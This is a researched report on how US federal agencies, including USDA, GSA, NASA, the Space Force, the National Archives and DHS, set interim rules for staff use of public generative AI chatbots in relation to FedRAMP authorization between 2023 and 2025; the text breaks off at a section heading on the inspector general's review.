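# US agencies' interim generative AI policies before FedRAMP-authorized tools

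## Why a public chatbot needed government authorization

In 2023 and 2024, US federal agencies wrote rules, most of them temporary, on whether staff could use generative AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text in response to a typed request, or prompt. The public versions, open to anyone on the vendors' websites, had not passed the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP reviews the security of cloud services so that many agencies can reuse one review. Cloud services are software and computing power that a vendor runs on its own machines and offers over the internet. Some agencies blocked the public chatbots, others allowed them with public information only, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) approved a short list with conditions.

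OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and by early 2023 a federal employee could use it at work by opening a browser tab. Nobody had to buy or install anything, which is when a security review would usually happen. Circular A-130, the general policy on managing government information from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, or OMB (2016), requires each agency to complete an authorization to operate (ATO) for every information system before using it. In an ATO, a senior official, called the authorizing official, formally decides to let a system run and accepts the risk. Agencies generally had no ATO for the ChatGPT website.

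The chatbot rules mostly depended on whether staff were typing public information or nonpublic information, which the government has not released. Both are federal information under OMB's definition, which covers everything the government creates, collects or processes, in any form, including published press releases. Nonpublic information includes drafts, personal data and controlled unclassified information, the official category for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. An employee who pastes a draft into a public chatbot gives a copy to a company that may have no contract with the agency.

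### How a cloud service gets authorized

FedRAMP began in December 2011, when Steven VanRoekel, then the federal chief information officer, issued the memo *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011). He told agencies to use FedRAMP when granting authorizations to operate (ATOs) for all their use of cloud services. The memo stayed in force until July 2024, so it governed agencies' first chatbot policies.

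1. The agency sets an impact level, according to the harm that a breach would do. The definitions come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, issued in 2004, covers losses of confidentiality (leaks), integrity (improper changes) and availability (outages). Low impact means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one. OMB tells agencies to place systems that hold personal data at moderate or high, as a general rule.
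2. The vendor puts in place the security controls for that level and describes them in a security plan. Controls are specific safeguards, such as encryption or multifactor login. They come from a NIST catalogue, and a Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, DHS and the General Services Administration (GSA), defined the FedRAMP version.
3. An accredited outside firm tests the controls and reports what it finds. The firm accepts no risk on the government's behalf. Its report joins the security plan, a schedule for fixing weaknesses and a plan for continuous monitoring in what officials call the authorization package.
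4. FedRAMP authorizes the service, by one of two paths. The Joint Authorization Board could grant a provisional authorization for agencies to build on. Otherwise one agency went first: in the sequence that FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization* set out in 2020, that agency signed its own ATO letter, and FedRAMP's office at GSA then reviewed the package and made its decision.
5. Every other agency that wants the service reads the package and issues an ATO of its own. The vendor, meanwhile, sends its agency customers monthly monitoring reports.

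The first agency's authorization of a product is "not a government-wide risk acceptance", according to FedRAMP's *Common Questions About Sponsoring Authorization*, but other agencies can reuse the evidence behind it. Under the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022, now in the U.S. Code as *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, an agency must presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate, though its head may show a "demonstrable need" for more. In 2024, OMB director Shalanda Young replaced the 2011 memo with memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*. Under the new memo, agency officials determine what risk is acceptable for their agency, and FedRAMP's director determines what risk is acceptable for anything that bears the FedRAMP name.

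(The vocabulary has since changed. In May 2026, by the changelog of FedRAMP (2026), "authorization" became "certification" and classes A to D replaced the impact levels. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, describes Class C as the one most akin to moderate.)

### When no FedRAMP authorization exists

On paper, an agency could still get an unreviewed service authorized. FedRAMP told agencies in its 2012 instructions that if a service was missing from its repository, they had to take it through the FedRAMP assessment themselves and could then grant an ATO. VanRoekel also required each agency to submit a list by 30 April each year of the cloud services that could not meet the requirements, with reasons and proposed resolutions. He seems to have accepted that some of those services would stay in use for a while.

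M-24-15 directs FedRAMP to set up procedures for a temporary authorization that lets agencies pilot a new cloud service for up to twelve months. The authorization then lapses unless the vendor is working toward a full one. Vendors generally don't need FedRAMP authorization before they can sell to agencies. Young allows agencies to make it a condition of a contract only where enough vendors could still compete or a legal exception applies. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs spelled out this rule for its own contracts in July 2026.

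In 2023, an agency could not have a consumer chatbot assessed without the vendor, which had to write the security plan and open its systems to the outside firm. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lacked their own FedRAMP approval and typically reached government customers through cloud providers that had already been through the review.

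A missing authorization means that no official has examined the service and accepted the risk. It does not show whether the service leaks data, which is a question for the review. Nor would a FedRAMP authorization stop a chatbot from giving false answers. "Integrity" in the NIST standard concerns improper modification or destruction of information, and neither has occurred when a chatbot invents a court case while running as its vendor designed it.

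### Public information and the scope of FedRAMP

Suppose an employee used ChatGPT only with information that the government had already published. Did the authorization rules apply at all?

The 2011 memo has no exception for public information and exempts only private clouds that an agency runs on its own premises for its own use. Read literally, "all" agency use of cloud services would include a web search. But the memo applies to agencies "procuring" cloud services that support their operations, and an employee who opens a free account has arguably procured nothing. Both readings are defensible, and agencies had to decide for themselves. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, did so in 2023 when it blocked public chatbots on its network.

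In the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which became law about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Congress required OMB to specify which cloud services fall within FedRAMP. OMB took nineteen months, and its draft memo gave little guidance in the meantime. LexBlog, a legal site, compared the draft with the final memo and found only two exclusions in the draft. One was for services that host no system operated by or for an agency, which might have covered a public chatbot under a generous reading. The exclusion for search engines and similar services appeared only in the final memo.

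M-24-15 confines FedRAMP to cloud services that handle federal information "on behalf of a Federal agency", and only unclassified information at that. It then lists six exclusions:

- systems that serve a single agency's operations on a cloud host and that the agency does not offer as a shared service;
- social media and communications platforms, within agency social media policy;
- search engines;
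- widely available services that provide commercial information and do not collect federal information;
- ancillary services whose compromise would pose a negligible risk;
- anything else that the FedRAMP Board excludes with the federal chief information officer's agreement.

The list of exclusions does not mention chatbots, though the exclusions for search engines and commercial information could plausibly cover them. In a draft interpretation from May 2025, FedRAMP chose the search engine exclusion, naming ChatGPT, Claude and Grok alongside Google and Bing, on condition that staff use "only public or non-sensitive federal information". In the draft's example, an employee asks a public chatbot how to fix a video conferencing system. The vendor may log the question, but it does not log it *for* the agency, so FedRAMP does not apply. Chatbot use can therefore fall outside the program even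 if the vendor keeps a copy of everything the employee types.

The final guidance, published that August, keeps the chatbot example and bases scope on how an agency uses a product. FedRAMP gives agencies four questions: whether the service will handle sensitive federal information that the agency must oversee, whether the agency needs its own centrally managed area of the service, whether the service will connect to agency security systems such as single sign-on, and whether other agencies could be expected to use it too. The service is in scope if all four answers are yes and out of scope if all four are no. For a free ChatGPT account used with public information, the first three answers are no and the fourth is yes, since any agency can open the same website. FedRAMP concedes that mixed answers are "complicated" and refers agencies to its examples, which list the public chatbot as out of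 scope.

The guidance treats coding assistants the same way. FedRAMP covers a tool such as GitHub Copilot or Claude Code when developers use it on a private repository with information the agency must protect, but not when they use it on code that is already public.

In early 2023 it was unclear whether a public chatbot could fall outside FedRAMP, and FedRAMP did not confirm that it could until August 2025. One test for the search engine exclusion is that the agency instructs users not to enter sensitive information, so whether a given prompt stays outside the program depends on the employee following that instruction. Even a question about public facts can reveal what an agency is considering. An agency that doubted its staff would follow the instruction had a reason to block the websites under both the old rules and the new ones.

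### GPT-4 with and without an authorization

FedRAMP authorizes services, not the models (trained networks) that generate the text. This distinction mattered little until the summer of 2023, when the same model became available to agencies through both authorized and unauthorized services.

On 1 August 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that the FedRAMP High authorization of Azure Commercial now covered Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Joint Authorization Board had approved the addition. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also ran ChatGPT. The authorization did not cover OpenAI's own ChatGPT website, because the review had examined Microsoft's systems and controls, and prompts typed into ChatGPT were sent outside those systems.

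Authorizations can also differ between services from the same company. Microsoft lists separate authorizations for Azure Government, its cloud for public-sector customers, and the August announcement concerned only the commercial cloud. Microsoft had already given Azure Government customers a way to connect to the service in the commercial cloud. ChatGPT obtained a FedRAMP authorization in 2026 as a separate workspace for government customers, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* directs those customers' software to its own web address. FedRAMP now advises agencies to confirm that they are using the certified version of a service.

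### One prompt by three routes

In the autumn of 2023, an agency analyst might want GPT-4 to shorten two pages of an unpublished draft regulation.

On the ChatGPT website, the analyst logs in to a personal account and pastes the text. OpenAI now holds the draft under consumer terms that the analyst accepted, which by default let the company train later models on users' conversations. The agency has no control over the account. Before a nonpublic draft could properly go there, the agency would have had to take the website through the FedRAMP process and issue an authorization to operate (ATO), and it had done neither. If the regulation were already public, the 2011 memo would not settle the matter, and the answer would depend on the agency's own policy. Under the 2025 guidance, that use needs only the agency's permission, not FedRAMP authorization.

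The analyst, or more likely a developer, sends the same two pages to GPT-4 from the agency's own Azure account. Microsoft holds and processes the text under its contract with the agency. The service has a FedRAMP High authorization, so the agency can presume the security assessment adequate for work at high impact or below. The agency still needs its own authorization to operate (ATO). FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* explains that this ATO applies to the agency's system and its use of the cloud service.

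The agency can also build its own chatbot on Azure. Staff log in to a chat page with their work credentials, and the page sends each prompt to GPT-4 on Azure and shows the reply. The agency decides whether to save conversations and for how long, and it can keep any logs in storage it controls, but Microsoft still processes the prompts under contract. Azure's FedRAMP authorization covers the part Microsoft runs, and an agency ATO covers the chatbot as a whole. The chatbot does not need its own FedRAMP authorization. M-24-15 excludes single-agency systems of this kind, and FedRAMP's help page on private cloud deployments repeats the exclusion, but in 2023 the only written exemption was still VanRoekel's, for clouds on an agency's own premises. Sharing the chatbot with other agencies could bring it into FedRAMP's scope. FedRAMP covers an Agriculture Department platform, for example, because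 other agencies run applications on it and share responsibility for its security.

An approved way for the analyst with the draft regulation to use GPT-4 became possible in August 2023, but Microsoft was offering only models for developers to build into their own applications. An agency without a chatbot had to build one and obtain an authorization to operate (ATO) for it before staff could use it.

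## Blocks, bans and the reasons agencies gave, 2023 to mid-2024

Several agencies wrote rules for public chatbots before August 2023, when Microsoft opened an authorized route to GPT-4. Some imposed a block, a technical measure that stops agency devices or networks from reaching a site. Others imposed a ban, a rule that forbids staff to use a tool even if they can reach the site. An employee with a personal phone can get around a block, so an agency that wanted to stop all use at work also needed a ban.

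### NASA, USDA and EPA in early 2023

NASA staff wanted ChatGPT within weeks of its release. FedScoop's *Inside NASA’s deliberations over ChatGPT* draws on more than 300 pages of internal emails. In them, one technology official complained in January that interns without the tool would spend time on "less important tasks". By mid-February Ed McLarney, the agency's AI lead, had been telling people informally that ChatGPT was not approved for IT use and that NASA data belonged only on NASA-approved systems.

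McLarney was also worried about delay. In March he warned colleagues that if NASA moved slowly it ran a "high risk of our customers going around us", and would have to fix the resulting problems later. The same month Karen Fallon, who directed information and data services in the chief information officer's organization, cautioned that enthusiasm was no reason to skip existing IT practices. When a researcher at the Goddard Space Flight Center asked about using GPT on code that was already public, McLarney told the team to keep NASA email addresses out of personal OpenAI accounts and to make sure both the code and the data were public and non-sensitive.

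NASA took a similar position in a May notice to its whole workforce. According to FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, an early 2024 survey of agency policies, NASA had not cleared public tools for widespread use on sensitive data and did not allow large language models (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) in production workflows. It cited security and limited accuracy.

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) was stricter. In a risk determination that March, USDA (2023) rated the risk of ChatGPT "HIGH" and recommended prohibiting it on all department networks. Officials there gave three reasons:

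- People could use ChatGPT to write phishing emails and malware, and could get around OpenAI's safeguards by rewording a request.
- Staff might enter controlled unclassified information, personal data or regulated data from the food and agriculture sector, which a breach could then expose.
- The answers might be misleading or wrong, and the federal government neither validates nor regulates them.

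The first reason is a weak argument for banning staff use, since criminals can write phishing emails with ChatGPT whether or not USDA employees can open it. USDA had also cited a software vulnerability, but OpenAI replied that it concerned an unrelated plugin for WordPress, the website-building software. FedScoop first reported the dispute. If OpenAI was right, the vulnerability did not support the ban, but USDA's concerns about data entry and wrong answers did not depend on it.

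In early May the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blocked ChatGPT and similar sites. The agency called the block an interim decision while it assessed legal, privacy and cybersecurity concerns. Federal News Network quotes the EPA's warning that giving information to AI tools could lead to data breaches, identity theft, financial fraud or "inadvertent release of privileged information". Employees with a compelling need could ask their information security officer for an exception.

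### GSA's block and its exceptions

The General Services Administration issued the most detailed of the early policies, a three-page instructional letter that David Shive, its chief information officer, signed on 9 June 2023. Shive described the purpose as "controlled access" and applied the letter to all employees and contractors. Its main provisions were:

- GSA blocks publicly available third-party chatbots, and the connections through which other software reaches their models, on its network and on government-issued devices.
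- Staff can get an exception for research relevant to their role, or for non-sensitive uses that involve public data or general questions. They fill in a form describing the intended use and acknowledge the rule against exposing internal data.
- Nobody may put nonpublic information into a prompt. This covers internal emails and work products as well as personal data and controlled unclassified information.
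- Staff may not use personal devices for government work, except devices that meet GSA's rules for employee-owned equipment.
- Models that GSA itself deploys need a GSA assessment and an authorization to operate (ATO). They need specific authorization to handle personal data, to have privileged access to GSA systems or to send data to systems without a GSA authorization.
- Staff who use a model to write software may give it only public code. A further clause keeps nonpublic code away from models unless the model's owner has an explicit policy of never retaining the code or training on it.
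- The approved user must manually check any generated code or publishable text for accuracy, suitability and intellectual property problems.

Shive also assigned GSA's security office to build a framework for approving individuals and groups, so the block was meant to allow exceptions from the start.

Nonpublic data is banned from prompts because the public models "are not authorized to process or store such data" and because the data might enter the training set and cause an unintentional breach. The code clause is less clear. Its first half limits staff to public code, but its second half seems to allow private code if the vendor has the right retention policy. At least in that second half, how the vendor handles the data matters more than whether it is authorized.

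### The Space Force pause

On 29 September 2023 Lisa Costa, the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, paused the use of government data in web-based generative AI tools. A Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes (2023) quotes Costa as saying that the tools "are not authorized" on government systems without specific approval. Costa cited cybersecurity, data handling and procurement requirements, and planned further guidance within about 30 days.

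The pause affected at least 500 users of Ask Sage, a platform that gives access to several companies' models, according to its founder, Nicolas Chaillan. Chaillan, who had been the first chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, complained to Costa and other defense officials that the Air Force had already approved his service and that the decision would put the United States "years behind China".

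Chaillan had a commercial interest, and the approval was narrower than his complaint suggested. A Pentagon spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that defense services could temporarily authorize Ask Sage for unclassified information releasable to the public. The company was still seeking authorization for controlled information. Chaillan still had a fair point about work with public information, because the pause covered a service that the department's rules allowed its branches to authorize.

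His other objection was close to McLarney's. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, Chaillan argued that people who lost access at work would turn to personal devices, creating more "shadow IT", meaning technology that staff use without their IT department's knowledge. Neither man offered figures on how many people would do this. Chaillan did say that some Defense Department users were paying Ask Sage's $30 monthly fee themselves, which suggests that some demand would persist despite a ban. The Pentagon told the magazine that it had to safeguard sensitive data and that people had raised valid concerns about whether the models' answers were traceable and correct.

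### USDA's wider ban

USDA extended its restrictions from ChatGPT to generative AI in general on 16 October 2023. In *Interim Guidance on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence at USDA*, chief information officer Gary Washington prohibited employees and contractors from using publicly available third-party tools in their official capacity or on government equipment. He explained that some sites might remain unblocked because the field was expanding so quickly, but that the prohibition still applied to them. It also covered official work on non-government equipment, such as personal phones.

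The other provisions set up a system for deciding what to allow:

- A Generative AI Review Board was to form within 30 days, with the chief data officer as chair. The other members were the chief technology officer, two representatives of USDA's operating divisions, and representatives for cybersecurity, legal affairs, equity and civil rights.
- The board had 90 days to set up a review process and would then meet monthly. No part of USDA could pilot or use generative AI on the network without its written approval, and existing projects had to pause until it had reviewed them.
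- An employee who wanted an exception needed the approval of their division's assistant chief information officer, who consulted data and security officials, before the request reached the board.
- Scientists could develop and test models for approved research without going to the board, provided that they updated their project plans and got their managers' approval. The exemption ended if anyone wanted to use the model outside research.
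- Staff could not use generative AI to translate or interpret for people applying to USDA programs, because of the "unacceptable risk of providing erroneous information". The board could consider exceptions.
- Entering personal or nonpublic information into a public tool counted as a prohibited release, which staff had to report to a privacy officer.
- Tools that USDA deployed with the board's approval still needed an assessment for "an authorization to test or operate".

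GSA let staff apply to use a public chatbot for general questions or public data. USDA had no separate category for these uses, so an employee who wanted help rewording a published leaflet had to use the same exception process as everyone else. Fear of data leaks does not fully explain this, because Washington listed false information, outdated answers, weak privacy protections and potential misuse as his general concerns. The translation rule is the clearest example in these policies of an agency banning a use because the answer might be wrong.

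Washington expected new federal rules soon and described the memo as temporary. Two weeks later, on 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which discouraged agencies from imposing general bans or blocks on generative AI. Biden told them instead to limit access to particular services where a specific risk assessment supported it, and to write guidelines for appropriate use. FedScoop noted that agencies were also supposed to work on suitable terms of service with vendors and protect government data. The order did not forbid bans, however, and several agencies kept theirs.

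### How far the policies differed

The Social Security Administration had blocked third-party generative AI tools on its devices by November 2023. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Major Management and Performance Challenges* (2023) explains that the agency wanted to prevent the release of personal, health or other nonpublic information. It also urges the agency to expand its use of AI while protecting that information.

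Two more departments confirmed blocks in early 2024, according to FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said that ChatGPT and similar commercial services were not available on its network, and that its guidance since July 2023 had kept sensitive information out of unapproved systems. The Department of Energy had a temporary block, with exceptions for business and mission needs. A spokesperson said the block had given the department's technology office a chance to remind users of existing policy. Energy had meanwhile opened a sandbox, a closed environment where staff could test generative AI.

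The Patent and Trademark Office let staff use generative AI inside its own test environment, but a 2023 memo barred them from using ChatGPT or Claude for work tasks anywhere else, according to WIRED's *The US Patent and Trademark Office Banned Staff From Using Generative AI*.

Other agencies in FedScoop's survey were less restrictive. The US Agency for International Development neither approved nor banned the tools, but discouraged staff from entering private data in an April memo. The State Department did not ban any type of software outright and allowed generative AI with unclassified information. That appears broader than a rule allowing only public information, since an unpublished draft can be unclassified. State was also modifying its terms of service with AI vendors. The Education Department conditionally approved public tools in October 2023, and the Department of Homeland Security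 approved a short list that autumn. The Justice Department applied its existing IT policies, and officials had not ruled out any uses.

Policies sometimes differed within a department. Health and Human Services did not exclude any particular vendor, but its National Institutes of Health prevented the use of generative AI in certain circumstances. Another of its agencies, the Administration for Children and Families, wrote an interim list of dos and don'ts that barred staff from sharing personal or health data with chatbots or relying on them for decisions.

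The survey is incomplete because Commerce, Housing and Urban Development, Transportation and Treasury did not respond, and the Labor Department did not answer FedScoop's questions on generative AI. It still shows that agencies with comparable information chose quite different rules. VA and State both held large amounts of sensitive data, but only VA blocked the websites.

### The National Archives and the reuse of prompts

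The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) did not block ChatGPT until 6 May 2024, six months after Biden's order. The block covered laptops, desktops, tablets and phones. NARA's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a staff notice from October of that year, had already told employees never to use agency information with chatbots. 404 Media's *National Archives Bans Employee Use of ChatGPT* (2024) quotes the explanation emailed to employees, which was that ChatGPT incorporates its users' input into its answers to other people, "with no limitations".

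ChatGPT did not pass one user's prompts directly into another user's conversation, although a bug in March 2023, which OpenAI fixed, did show some users the titles of other people's chats. The risk came from OpenAI's default right to train on consumer chats. A model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data, so an employee's text could in principle appear in someone else's answer months later. Since April 2023, users had been able to turn off training on their conversations, and OpenAI did not train on its business customers' data by default. GSA's letter had described the risk more accurately a year earlier, as data that might train a public model and come out later.

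Keith Day, NARA's chief information security officer, gave a better account in a memo that Federal News Network quotes. He told employees that such services keep inputs for further training, and that NARA could not have its data removed once it was in the data set. This was still too sweeping because it left out the opt-out setting. But each employee had to turn that setting on, and NARA could not check personal accounts. An agency could reasonably block the site for those reasons without believing that ChatGPT passes prompts straight to strangers.

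Day said NARA was exploring Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini as replacements, because they would hold agency inputs in a private repository. NARA had blocked only ChatGPT, so its measure was narrower than GSA's and arguably closer to what Biden had asked for.

### Was missing FedRAMP authorization the reason?

The table sets the agencies' reasons beside what they wrote or said about authorization.

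| Agency | Date | Measure | Stated reason | Wording on authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDA | March 2023 | Recommended ban on ChatGPT | Misuse, data exposure, wrong answers | "replace with secure approved products" |
| EPA | May 2023 | Block, exceptions on request | Legal, privacy and security concerns | Staff "not authorized" to use AI tools |
| NASA | May 2023 | Limits on sensitive data and production use | Security, limited accuracy | "not cleared" for widespread use on sensitive data, in FedScoop's summary |
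| GSA | June 2023 | Block, exceptions by form | Leaks and reuse in training | "not authorized to process or store such data" |
| Space Force | September 2023 | Pause | Cybersecurity, data handling, procurement | "are not authorized" without specific approval |
| USDA | October 2023 | Ban, review board | False answers, privacy, misuse | Approved tools assessed for "an authorization to test or operate" |
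| Social Security | By November 2023 | Block | Release of nonpublic information | None in the inspector general's account |
| Interior | By early 2024 | Limits on nonpublic data | Disclosure of data | No nonpublic data "unless or until" the agency authorizes the system |
| VA | Confirmed early 2024 | Block on most chat sites | Loss of control over data | "not approved IT systems" (September 2024) |
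| Energy | Confirmed early 2024 | Block, exceptions by need | Reminder of existing policies | None reported for the block |
| National Archives | May 2024 | Block on ChatGPT | Reuse of prompts | None in the quoted messages |

None of this wording mentions FedRAMP. Even the letter from GSA, which runs the program, refers only to systems that are "not authorized". FedRAMP is still relevant, because an agency's own authorization to operate (ATO) for a cloud service would normally rest on a FedRAMP review, and the officials who wrote these policies would have known that. But "not authorized" can also mean that the agency has not given permission, which seems to be how EPA and the Space Force used it.

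The exceptions show the agencies' reasons more clearly than the terms they used. GSA let staff approved through a form use the same unauthorized websites for public information, so missing authorization alone was not enough to rule out a site. The permitted use differed from the forbidden one in the information entered in the prompt. Interior similarly made authorization a condition for entering nonpublic data. Agencies mostly addressed accuracy by telling staff to check the output, and only USDA's translation rule prohibited a particular task over that concern.

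FedRAMP does appear by name in agencies' later AI compliance plans. In March 2024 OMB issued M-24-10, its first government-wide policy on agencies' use of AI, which gave agencies 180 days to publish the plans. The template asked them to describe barriers to responsible use. *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo* reports that FedScoop found 22 of the plans that September. They are imperfect evidence about the blocks because officials wrote most of them a year or more after agencies imposed the first blocks.

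VA's plan comes closest to citing lack of approval as the reason for a block. Charles Worthington, the department's chief AI officer, wrote in *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) that VA blocked most commercial chat websites "as they are not approved IT systems". He added that VA loses control of data typed into an unapproved tool, and that some services' terms let them use that data for other purposes. He mentioned FedRAMP only in a passage on VA's cloud platforms, where the choice of AI services had grown as more of them gained FedRAMP approval.

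The other plans give less detail. The General Services Administration's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024) refers to FedRAMP's new framework for moving emerging technologies up its review queue. By then, GSA's policy let employees use public AI tools for non-sensitive purposes, including training. At the National Archives, Gulam Shakir's *NARA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) listed data quality and bias, transparency, privacy and security, and skills gaps as the potential barriers, but did not include FedRAMP.

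In its 2024 plan, quoted by MeriTalk, the Department of Energy said that staff could not use advanced AI tools from leading cloud providers because "many critical services are awaiting FedRAMP authorization". Even after FedRAMP approved a service, the department's own security practices delayed its release to developers. The government versions of cloud products also lacked some features of the commercial ones.

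This is a direct statement that missing FedRAMP authorization kept AI tools from federal staff, but it concerns cloud providers' services, not the ChatGPT website. In June 2024, FedScoop reported that Energy Department headquarters was using the public version of ChatGPT and unblocking it for employees who could "justify a need". Employees could therefore get permission to use a consumer chatbot that had no FedRAMP authorization while more advanced services from the department's cloud vendors were still awaiting theirs.

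The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) repeats the complaint about waiting and says FedRAMP authorization is necessary to protect confidential and other protected information from "unauthorized or inadvertent disclosure".

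## Conditional approval at Homeland Security, 2023 to 2025

In the autumn of 2023, while other agencies were blocking or banning public chatbots, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave staff conditional approval to use a few named ones. These tools were not authorized for nonpublic information.

In his September 2023 testimony to a House subcommittee, *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, the department's chief information officer, Eric Hysen, promised guidance on using commercial generative AI with "open-source information", meaning publicly available information. He issued the guidance on 24 October as Policy Statement 139-07. DHS published it in November, around the same time as a privacy impact assessment, PIA-097, which describes how the tools could expose personal information and what the department would do about it.

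The policy statement predates President Biden's order against general bans by six days. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*, Hysen said that DHS had still used the order in writing the statement. He said the department had worked with the White House while the order was being prepared and had anticipated some of its requirements.

### How DHS approved a tool

Hysen committed DHS to keeping a list of conditionally approved tools. To get on the list, a tool had to pass a four-step review, the Gen AI Tool Conditional Approval Process, in which DHS analyzed each tool individually. The factors, according to MeriTalk, included:

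- the tool's potential uses;
- privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and legal issues;
- security;
- the vendor's terms of service.

Hysen's office led the work. The other offices involved were the Science and Technology Directorate, the Privacy Office, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and the department's lawyers, according to DHS's summary of the privacy assessment (DHS, 2023).

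The first four tools were ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat, Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's text-to-image generator DALL-E 2. FedScoop's 2024 article *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* adds a fifth from the same privacy assessment, the writing assistant Grammarly.

DHS also posted an amendment to OpenAI's terms of service on its website. Under the amendment, content that the agency and its users generate "may meet the definition of Federal records", and DHS decides whether it does. DHS is responsible for any required retention of those records, and OpenAI promises to work with the department in good faith so that storage meets the legal requirements. Enid Zhou of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that it was unclear whether the clause covered prompts, answers or both. She also doubted that officials handling freedom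 of information requests could or would search records in OpenAI's systems.

Zhou's second doubt applies even if employees follow every rule about what they type. A question about a published report may be a government record even though it contains no secrets, and a private company holds a copy.

### What employees had to do

An employee who wanted to use an approved tool had to meet several conditions:

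- The employee's supervisor had to agree first.
- The employee had to complete DHS training on generative AI, as well as the department's annual courses on cybersecurity and protecting personal information. In late 2023 DHS held the generative AI training every week.
- The employee had to follow a set of rules of behavior for generative AI.
- Only open-source information could go into the tool.

Hysen's examples of suitable work were researching public information, preparing for meetings, developing briefing materials and writing first drafts "that a human would subsequently review". The *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, the department's public list of its AI uses, later repeated these examples and added that staff could generate images and computer code. The limit to public information applied to the tools in general, so it presumably also barred staff from putting the department's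 private code in prompts.

Suppose a border officer has to brief a manager on a newly published government audit of waiting times at ports of entry. If the officer has completed the training and has a supervisor's permission, they can paste the whole report into ChatGPT, ask for a one-page summary and check the summary against the original. They may not paste in the department's draft reply to the auditors, even with the names deleted, because the rest of the text is still nonpublic.

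An employee could easily break the rule without noticing when asking a follow-up question. If the officer asks whether the auditors' findings support moving staff from one named port to another next spring, the prompt discloses an internal plan even though it quotes no document. The officer could still write that part of the briefing without the chatbot and combine it with the chatbot's summary in a word processor.

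### Limiting the information instead of authorizing the tool

An authorization to operate (ATO) depends on how well a system protects information. DHS instead used conditional approval to keep information that needed protection out of the system, so a breach at OpenAI would expose mostly information that was already public.

FedRAMP authorization is not among the approval factors MeriTalk lists, and the conditions on users do not include an ATO. DHS may have thought the authorization rules did not apply. It describes the approved products as "tools not procured for use for specific Department missions", which resembles the argument that the 2011 FedRAMP memo covered only cloud services an agency was "procuring". But that argument is weaker for DHS than for an agency with no vendor agreement, because DHS amended a vendor's terms, which is closer to procurement than an employee opening a free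 account.

Hysen told FedScoop in late 2023 that the policy applied only to public tools, not to any plans to build generative AI into DHS's IT. In its March 2024 AI roadmap, the department promised a sandbox where a first group of users could experiment with language models in their own systems. Federal News Network noted that the sandbox could let parts of DHS explore more sensitive tasks, which the policy on commercial tools ruled out.

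Even if employees enter only public information, a chatbot's output can contain personal information, for example when the prompt asks about a named person. The privacy assessment covers more than a dozen risks, including that DHS might mishandle such output. DHS called this risk "partially mitigated" because staff had to take training and follow the rules of behavior. It rated the risk of inadequate training as mitigated because every user had to complete the course before using a tool. That rating is generous, since requiring a course does not show that the course is adequate.

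DHS relied on human review to catch wrong answers, which FedRAMP does not test for. Michael Boyce, who directed DHS's AI Corps, a team of AI specialists, said in 2024 that people wanted "almost like a FedRAMP-like process for the AI specific risks" of these tools. MeriTalk reports that he saw limits to such a program and thought OMB's memo did not envision one. DHS's own process, a small attempt at something similar, considered civil rights and likely uses, which a cloud security review does not cover, but it was not a substitute for an outside firm's test of a vendor's security.

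### Hysen's case for encouraging use

Hysen wrote in the policy statement that DHS "must enable and encourage" responsible use of commercial tools. His main argument, he told FedScoop, was that DHS deals with more members of the public each day than any other federal agency, and that officers could spend more time on security if they spent less on routine paperwork. He had also found the tools valuable in his own work. He credited Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Homeland Security secretary, who had tried ChatGPT at home soon after its release and asked how the department could use it.

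Hysen had better evidence for other kinds of AI than for chatbots. He testified that machine learning models had led border officers to 240 seizures so far that year, and that investigators had used AI to enhance old images in an operation that identified 311 unknown victims of child sexual abuse. These results showed that systems that find patterns in travel records or sharpen images had been useful to DHS, but not that ChatGPT would save an employee time on a briefing. For that, Hysen had plausible examples and his own experience, which was perhaps all that anyone could offer in 2023.

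In FedScoop's *Homeland Security employees expressing ‘good interest’ in using public generative AI tools*, Hysen described "clear demand" but said the department was not specifically tracking how much employees used each tool. A year later, Boyce wrote that thousands of employees had received training and were using the tools. This suggests that the scheme reached well beyond a small pilot, but it does not show how often employees used the tools or whether the results were good.

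In March 2025, the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, required every command, office and program to report any AI it was using, including commercial products on the web. The order, *Data, Analytics, and AI Technical Authority, Competencies, and Use Case Inventorying Requirements* (2025), cited Policy Statement 139-07, which was by then more than sixteen months old.

### The inspector general's review

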